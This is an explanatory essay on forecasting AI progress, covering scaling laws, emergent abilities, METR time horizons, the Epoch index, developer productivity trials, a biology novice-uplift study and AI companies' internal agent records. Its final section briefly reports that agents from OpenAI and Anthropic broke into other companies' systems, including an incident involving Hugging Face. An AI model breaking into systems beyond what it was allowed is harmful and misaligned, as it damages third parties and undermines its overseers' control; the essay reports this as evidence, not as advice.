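Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with ten times the compute can make both the model and the training text about 3.2 times larger. With the exponents Korinek quotes, 0.34 and 0.28, this shrinks the second term to 68% of its previous value and the third to 72%. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about 30% of the loss above E.

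The language model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis implied that a model a quarter of the size, trained on about four times as much text, would do better with the same compute. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. In one of their three analyses, the largest training run used about 1/190 of Gopher's compute, so that analysis's prediction extended well beyond its data.

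In an earlier scaling law, published in 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers then trained ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the difference between this law and their own to a training setting that Kaplan's team had kept the same for short and long runs, which made the short runs look worse than they should have. When all the experiments share a flaw like this, a formula can fit their results closely and still give wrong predictions.

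The loss formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* is also more reliable within the range of its data than outside it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it. When the researchers fitted it only to smaller runs and predicted larger ones, the errors grew with the difference in compute. They were promoting a rival formula, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses, but predicting large runs from small ones is the test that matters for forecasting.

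### From prediction error to task scores

Predicting whether a model will be able to add two numbers or write a program requires forecasting its loss and then predicting its task scores from that loss. The second step is harder than the first.

Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the grader accepts only a perfect answer. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gives a perfect answer with probability p^10. The loss on each token is −ln p.

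| Loss per token | Chance that each token is right | Average wrong tokens per answer | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The loss and the number of wrong tokens both roughly halve from each row to the next, while the share of perfect answers rises from almost none to most. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model in the table would more likely than not score zero, and a reader could easily conclude that such models cannot do the task.

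One mistake often leads to another, so real errors are not independent. At a given error rate, more answers are perfect when the errors are concentrated in fewer answers. In the extreme case, where each answer is either all right or all wrong, a model that gets 80% of tokens right would give perfect answers 80% of the time, instead of the 11% expected if errors were independent. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know both how common errors are and how they cluster.

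*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes much of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models place on wrong options. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% will choose it if the three other options have 20% each, but not if one of them has 45%. Scaling laws for loss do not predict how the remaining probability will divide among the wrong answers.

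### The dispute over sudden gains

In 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues at Google and several universities argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities appear in large models without warning. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating the scores of small models.

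One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores jumped. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion. The threshold therefore depends on how developers build and train a model as well as on its size.

A sudden gain also overturned a finding of failure on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training method might be the cause. PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance without the major design change they had proposed.

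Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sudden jumps in ability came from how researchers score answers. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The share of perfect answers rose sharply with model size, but when the researchers scored the same answers by how many tokens needed changing, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance.

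Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed sudden gains. More than 92% of the claimed gains occurred under two scoring rules that give full marks or none. That percentage is weak evidence by itself, because widely used scoring rules would account for many of the cases anyway. Their rescoring of LaMDA's answers is more convincing. On tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

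Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss fell steadily in small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring rules were at best part of the explanation, and they could not use the fall in loss to predict when scores would rise.

Later experiments found jumps that remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different points in their training on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on C-Eval, a similar Chinese test. The researchers measured performance by accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. All three began to improve only after the loss had fallen below a certain level.

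*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a different kind of jump. Researchers trained models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which controls the randomness in training. The models fell into two groups, one much better than the other, even on a continuous score. If a team trains only one model of each size, a jump between two sizes could therefore be partly luck.

All-or-nothing scoring explains many, but not all, sudden gains. A forecaster who has only the final scores of small models can easily miss an ability that is about to appear. Finer measurements may give some warning, but the jump is still real for users, because a calculator that is right 1% of the time is useless even if its errors are getting smaller.

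### OpenAI's advance predictions for GPT-4

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI trained smaller models with the same methods, fitted a curve to their losses, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after GPT-4's training run began. The prediction was highly accurate, even though none of the smaller models had used more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute.

The company also predicted how often GPT-4 would write correct programs on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. It used models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute and the formula

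−average of log(pass rate) = α/C^k

where C is training compute, and α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It recorded its predictions before training ended. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

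OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's performance is good evidence that a developer can predict some abilities of its own next model. But OpenAI used only problems that every model had solved at least once in many attempts, which excluded the problems most likely to produce a sudden gain. The company did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

The GPT-4 Technical Report also includes a trend that would have misled forecasters. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible without being swayed by how it turned out. Earlier models did worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

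A later method may detect weak abilities earlier. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends OpenAI's approach to predict the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will usually fail on a single try, but has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. Researchers can then see improvement in models that would otherwise all score about zero.

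### How often task scores follow a regular curve

HumanEval might have been unusually predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. For 18 of them (39%), scores rose in a straight line after a simple mathematical transformation of the loss.

On some of the other 28 tasks, larger models did worse, or scores rose and then fell. Others showed no trend, or so much noise that a trend would be hard to use. A few showed breakthroughs, where scores stayed flat and then rose steeply.

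Lourie and colleagues also compared two research teams' results on ten tasks both had used. On CommonsenseQA, the test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean curve in one team's data and changed direction in the other's. The teams had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one team found no trend because its models were too similar in loss, but a trend appeared across a wider range of models.

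The 39% figure therefore describes one set of experiments, and better methods might raise it. Many of the models were also small. The second team's models had between 20 million and 1 billion parameters, and models of that size cannot do some of the tasks at all. A task with no trend among small models may still have one among large models, but a forecaster with only the small models could not have found it.

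The choice of training text seems to be an important source of irregularity. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds closely to ability when the training text stays the same, even if the model's size or design changes. A developer can keep its training text fixed during an experiment, but outsiders who compare models from different companies, or from one company in different years, usually cannot know how the text differs.

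### Predicting hard tasks from easier ones

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using scores on easy tests to predict performance on hard ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the results of 77 public models on eight common benchmarks. The scores rose and fell together so closely that one combined measure accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three accounted for about 97%.

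Within a family of models built in the same way, the measures rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S ≈ θ·log C + ν

S is a measure of capability, C is compute, and θ and ν are constants for each model family. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but models with the same capability should perform similarly on a new task, whatever their family.

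The researchers tested this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. For two of them, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, they fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were accurate and much better than those based on compute alone. The other two tasks, both arithmetic, were too easy for this split, so they fitted those curves to an even weaker group of models.

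They also published their formulas in May 2024 and waited for new models. By September they had results from 20, including Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most capable open models at the time, and the predictions still held. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, because the researchers could not have adjusted the formulas to suit the new models.

Ruan and colleagues used weaker models' scores to predict GPT-4's scores on two tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. They kept only one or two models per test to check the predictions, so this result is less certain. They also predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting would help stronger models, which partly answers the question of which techniques will keep working as models improve.

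The method can forecast a new model's performance on a new task only after someone has tested the model on the easy benchmarks or estimated its capability from its compute. The compute estimate assumes that the developer hasn't changed its methods. The new task must also depend on the abilities that the easy benchmarks measure. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) compared a single index with several separate factors on economic benchmarks, and its validity tests gave conflicting results.

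### How METR measures a time horizon

Measuring a trend over time requires a scale that remains useful for longer than one benchmark. METR uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The original tasks range from single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds to research problems meant to take an expert eight hours. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the shortest tasks.

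METR measures or estimates how long a person needs for each task, runs a model on all of them, and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same shape as the one used in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with human time as the measure of difficulty. A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, and the model may finish them much faster or slower.

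METR then plots the horizons against the models' release dates. In January 2026, it replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228 and recalculated the trend (METR, 2026).

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
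| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Estimated growth over one year ranges from 3.6-fold to 17-fold, depending on the trend's starting year. A recent starting year captures a change of pace sooner but leaves fewer models to fit, and METR gives no confidence interval for the trend since 2024. The top row of the new results uses old values for the three earliest models.

The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The trend since 2023 implies 21-fold growth over two years on the original suite and 48-fold growth on the new one. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) treats the connection between the two suites as a stress test, because few models have results on both.

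The human task times are another weak point. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Witkin also objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. If every human time were double the true value, all the horizons would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that grow with task length would be more serious because they would change the trend.

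### Where the tasks ran out

To set an upper bound on a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and by early 2026 it had few left. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the trend since 2023. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical accident.

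The suite reached its measurement limit with Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. The 50% horizon would therefore not clearly show whether the next model was twice as capable or ten times as capable.

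Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this ceiling applies to 50% success. METR can still measure horizons at 80% success, because models fail often enough on the same tasks. He also notes that a 50% bar does not measure reliability, and that the tasks cover only software.

### The trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it is less likely than a single benchmark to run out of hard tasks all at once. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The average gain was about 10 points a year over the first period and 16 over the second. Epoch AI's own trend line rises about 14 points a year since September 2024.

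Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, relates the index to METR's results. Among the models METR tested, about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, this gives

14/5 = 2.8 doublings a year

or one every 4.3 months, almost exactly the 131 days that METR found for 50% horizons since 2023. The agreement is partly built in, because the five-point rule comes from METR's own measurements. Naam himself rejects these horizons as a guide to real work, and cites company data with far shorter ones.

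Mythos Preview's time horizon looked like a leap, but Marcus notes, citing a graph by Naam, that the model was close to the existing trend on the Epoch index. The model may have improved more at software than at other things, or the time horizon estimate may have been too uncertain to show how large the improvement was.

Trends based on public models can also miss a change of pace inside companies. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR investigated Anthropic and estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems that help with the research. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

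If AI is speeding up its own development, growth could continue to accelerate, but if growth depends on spending, it will slow when companies can no longer increase their budgets as quickly. If the index rises by 14 points over the next year, the five-point rule implies that 80% horizons will be about 7 times as long. If it rises by 28 points, they would be about 48 times as long.

### From 50% success to 80%

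A model that fails half the time is of little use for work that is hard to check. The horizons can give a rough idea of when a more reliable model will arrive.

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. For a later model to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 289 minutes, the 80% horizon has to grow by a factor of 289/27, or about 10.7:

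log₂(289/27) ≈ 3.4 doublings

| Doubling time | Time to close the gap | Date, counting from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | September 2026 |
| 4 months | 14 months | January 2027 |
| 7 months | 24 months | November 2027 |

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The calculation assumes that 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons, and Witkin describes the two rates as similar.

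Progress was faster than any of these rates. In May 2026, less than six months after Opus 4.5 came out, METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was 186 minutes, which is 2.8 of the 3.4 doublings. A doubling time of four months would have predicted about 70 minutes by then, and seven months about 47. Naam puts the Mythos figure at four hours, which would make the forecasts too low by even more.

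Some of the difference may come from the change of suite, because Opus 4.5's 27 minutes was measured on the original tasks and Mythos Preview's 186 minutes on the new ones. METR's published comparison of the suites covers only 50% horizons, where Opus 4.5 gained 11% and GPT-5 gained 55%. If the new suite had also raised Opus 4.5's 80% horizon by 55%, to 42 minutes, Mythos Preview would still have been 2.2 doublings ahead, or one doubling every two and a half months. But two models are too few to establish a new trend, and both measurements are uncertain.

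Many jobs need more than 80% reliability. Extending the curve that passes through Opus 4.5's two horizons gives a horizon of about 7 minutes at 90% success and 2 minutes at 95%. Going from 2 minutes to 289 minutes would take 7.3 doublings, or 29 months at four months per doubling. These figures depend on the curve keeping its shape at success rates for which METR has published no horizons. If a model makes occasional careless mistakes even on very short tasks, it might never reach 95% success at any task length.

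## From test scores to real work

Benchmark designers usually choose tasks that a program can score, and they put everything a model needs into the question. Real work is rarely set up this way, so a model can do well on a test and still be little help with the job the test imitates. Trials with real users and records from inside AI companies give some idea of how test scores differ from usefulness at work, though developers have since replaced most of the models in those trials.

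### What changes outside a test

People at work leave out whatever seems obvious to them. R&D World, reporting on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, describes a question that spread online in February 2026 about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. You have to drive, because the car needs to be there, but 42 of the 53 models that a company called Opper tested advised walking. A colleague's request may contain several unstated requirements like this one, whereas a careful benchmark writer would probably reword a question to state them.

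Benchmark questions also tend to come from people who know the subject and its vocabulary. A beginner may leave out an important detail or accept a wrong answer because it sounds right.

Even a good answer takes time to check. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes by hand, the model succeeds with probability p, and writing the request and checking the result take c minutes in total. If the person redoes every failed task by hand, the model saves time on average only when

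c < p × T

A model that succeeds 80% of the time on a one-hour task saves time if asking it and checking its answer take less than 48 minutes. A specialist who could do the same task in 20 minutes saves time only if asking and checking take less than 16. The same model can therefore help a newcomer and slow down a specialist. This calculation assumes that the person catches every mistake and can't use any of a failed attempt. The model is less useful if some mistakes get through, but being able to salvage part of a failed attempt makes it more useful.

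For many jobs, no program can check whether the work is good, which affects training as well as testing. Developers find reinforcement learning harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Scores on checkable tasks may therefore rise faster than performance on the rest of a job.

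### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial, in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI. The 16 developers had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. They defined each task before its coin flip, so they couldn't appear more productive with AI just because the same work was split into more pieces.

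The trial ran from February to June 2025. When developers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics specialists had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning specialists had predicted 38%. The measured time increased by 19% when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

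That estimate is adjusted because the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder. Without the adjustment, tasks took 34% longer with AI. The developers also reported their own working times, although the researchers compared some of these with screen recordings.

The Copilot experiment that found a 56% speedup was much closer to a benchmark than METR's trial was. Becker and colleagues explain that its participants built a very basic web server and could see the automatic tests it had to pass. Models had probably seen many similar programs in training. The projects in METR's trial averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality rules, many of which depended on unwritten knowledge.

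Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. The slowdown was worse on tasks they knew well, as the formula for checking effort would predict. But with only 16 developers, the researchers could not separate the possible causes of the slowdown, and they call this part of their analysis speculative.

They also had early evidence that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution by itself. But it typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Such work might pass an automatic test, but maintainers would reject it, as they would many of the passing fixes on SWE-bench Verified.

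Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 25 points below GPT-6 Astra. By the rule that five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon, the gap is five doublings. The trial is good evidence that benchmark results and expert opinion overstated how useful early-2025 tools were to these developers, but weak evidence about what the same developers could do with today's models.

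METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | AI tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers (10) | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
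| Second trial, new developers (47) | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some volunteers. Some developers ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The withheld tasks were probably those on which AI helps most, so METR regards its estimates as a likely lower bound.

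It is hard to say how much the missing tasks would change the result. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the missing tasks resembled that second group, including them would not raise the average above 12%. But even a few tasks that shrank from 20 hours to two could raise the average substantially.

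### More code and more software

Speeding up one part of a job may not increase output by the same amount. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks, and these steps can delay a release even when the code is written quickly.

This is a reason to be cautious about forecasts based on the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies each researcher's total output had more than doubled. He had to assume that each line was as good and as concise as before, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his model and conclusion. Becker and colleagues warn that AI can lead programmers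 to write longer code that does the same thing. Research at Anthropic is different from releasing software, so the 30% figure does not refute Kwa's estimate.

### Health advice from chatbots

Bean and colleagues (2026), also at Oxford, studied members of the public who used chatbots to make medical decisions. Axios reported that AI often gave wrong health advice, mostly because of how people asked their questions. A model's score on a medical exam would not reveal this problem, because the exam supplies the relevant symptoms in clear language, while a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention.

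The participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, objected that the study covered only these three models and that OpenAI had since upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. His objection applies more to the rate of wrong advice than to the finding about users. A newer model may have more medical knowledge, but it still can't account for a symptom the user leaves out unless it asks. A new trial with ordinary users could test whether newer models ask better questions.

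Such trials are unusual in medicine. R&D World reports that nearly half of the more than 500 clinical AI studies in one review used exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data. Most forecasts about AI in clinics therefore depend on evidence gathered outside clinics.

Some medical uses of AI have done well in practice. In some health systems, doctors spent up to 83% less time writing notes from patient visits when AI drafted them. That is the best reported result, and a typical saving may be much smaller. Checking a draft is quick because the doctor was at the visit and knows what happened.

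### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Language models do better than experts on some written tests of biological knowledge, which has raised concern that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 the internet alone.

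The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Without instructions or help from staff, they attempted five tasks that together modelled part of the process of producing a virus. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

| Result | With language models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
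| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The trial was planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because few people finished in either group, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result doesn't show that the models were useless.

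Other measures suggest a modest benefit. On the cell-growing task, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner, although the difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. The researchers also combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

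Participants had trouble getting as much help from the models as benchmark scores would suggest. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing genetic sequences, and a beginner had little chance of noticing. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture could have shown the model what was going wrong. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to hold and move equipment.

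The models were among the best available in mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants got GPT-5 only in the last two weeks or so. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that the trial's completion rates would be 12% without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both how well the beginners would do and how much AI would help them.

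### Naam's comparison of benchmarks and company records

AI companies have begun to publish records of how often agents complete work that their own researchers assign. In November 2026, Naam compared these records with time horizons that he inferred from benchmarks. He estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons implied by the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 and 41 times as long:

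33 × 16 minutes ≈ 8.8 hours

41 × 9 minutes ≈ 6.2 hours

A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, so if horizons in real work doubled every 4.3 months, they would take almost two years to reach the level the benchmarks already imply. Naam expects a longer wait because he finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

In the November edition of *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of tasks needing two to four hours of human work, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding on 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of assignments to launch them, and 25% of assignments to write code for running finished models.

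TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that some work that looked finished contained mistakes that took substantial effort to correct. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, and that humans remain involved even where some components are becoming automated.

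### Whether the two horizons are comparable

The 33-fold figure combines several differences, and only some of them concern what AI can do.

| | METR's tests | OpenAI's internal records |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A suite that METR selects | Whatever researchers give to agents |
| Human time | Timed or estimated by METR | Estimated for each task |
| Who decides success | Mostly automatic scoring | An AI classifier that reviews the work |
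| Unclear results | Rare, because tasks have scoring rules | Left out of the September figures |

The human completion times may be the biggest problem. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise, but Naam notes that a specialist in a task's exact area could often finish much faster, by some estimates up to ten times faster. An OpenAI researcher might need 16 minutes for a task that METR would count as 160 minutes. If the full factor of ten applied, the differences would shrink to 3.3 and 4.1, or about two doublings. However, OpenAI describes its measure only as the estimated time a human would take, so the right correction could be much smaller.

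Extrapolation accounts for another part of the difference. METR's measured 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was 186 minutes, about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. The remaining factor of almost three could be right, but it comes from using the Epoch index to estimate horizons for stronger models, not from measuring them.

The mix of tasks at the companies also changes. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose half of all assignments are monitoring, with 79% success, and half are writing code, with 25% success. The overall success rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to three-quarters of assignments, the rate rises to about 66% without any improvement in the agents.

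The bias can also go the other way, because researchers who trust an agent may give it harder and vaguer work, which would hide some of its progress. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Some requests may also have been impossible, or the agent's tools may have failed. Naam raised his OpenAI estimate to allow for these cases and says the remaining uncertainty does not change his overall conclusion.

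The two reports also count success differently. In the September edition, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The November figures cover tasks that agents completed on their own. An agent that needs one correction on a six-hour task fails a test of autonomy but may still save its user most of a day.

The choice of an 80% success rate matters even more for the trend. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check if we fit the same kind of curve as METR and place each range of task lengths at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

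| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but kept failing at some short ones. Naam's claim of slow growth would then hold for work that needs reliable results, but not for work where a 50% chance of success is enough. The 80% result is less certain because it extends a line through two points to tasks far shorter than those in either group. Changes in what researchers delegate could also explain part of either trend.

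Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons overstate how long an agent can work reliably on its own inside an AI company, but the size of the overstatement is much less certain than "33 times" suggests.

### The case for faster progress

METR published its own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in the same month as Naam's comparison. It evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

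The models did worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. These results support Naam's view that performance on checkable work does not carry over fully to the rest of research. They also suggest that better tests can reveal part of the difference without access to company records.

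People inside the companies value the agents highly. In an OpenAI survey, researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Asked separately about staff, they gave a median of 40%. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. These answers suggest that agents are useful for more than 16-minute jobs. But enthusiasm is not a measure of productivity, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

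METR's investigation of Anthropic is the strongest evidence that imperfect agents can greatly speed up research, even if they can work autonomously only for short periods. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the company's roughly twofold acceleration to AI use. Staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, with few fully autonomous contributions.

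The Anthropic estimate also has weaknesses. METR measured progress with an index of easily checked tasks, which it said could exaggerate the real improvement. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Employees estimated in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

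Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation from the investigation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Naam expects much slower progress because agents rarely complete long assignments reliably. Their disagreement depends largely on whether research can keep accelerating while people still choose the problems and check the results. If those human tasks become the bottleneck, better scores on checkable work will produce smaller and smaller gains. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort. METR saw no major obstacle to another year of progress at Anthropic but had little confidence in that conclusion.

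### Cyberattacks in tests and in the real world

Real-world performance doesn't always lag behind test results. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published results from simulated cyberattacks by AI models. Simulations are limited as forecasts because a real company may have defences and staff that the test leaves out. But agents developed by OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into other companies' systems that year, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet*.

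OpenAI paused some training after one such incident, which involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Before these disclosures, it was reasonable to doubt that simulation results would carry over to real systems. The incidents are demonstrations, so they don't establish how often an attack would succeed or how agents would do against a well-defended target.

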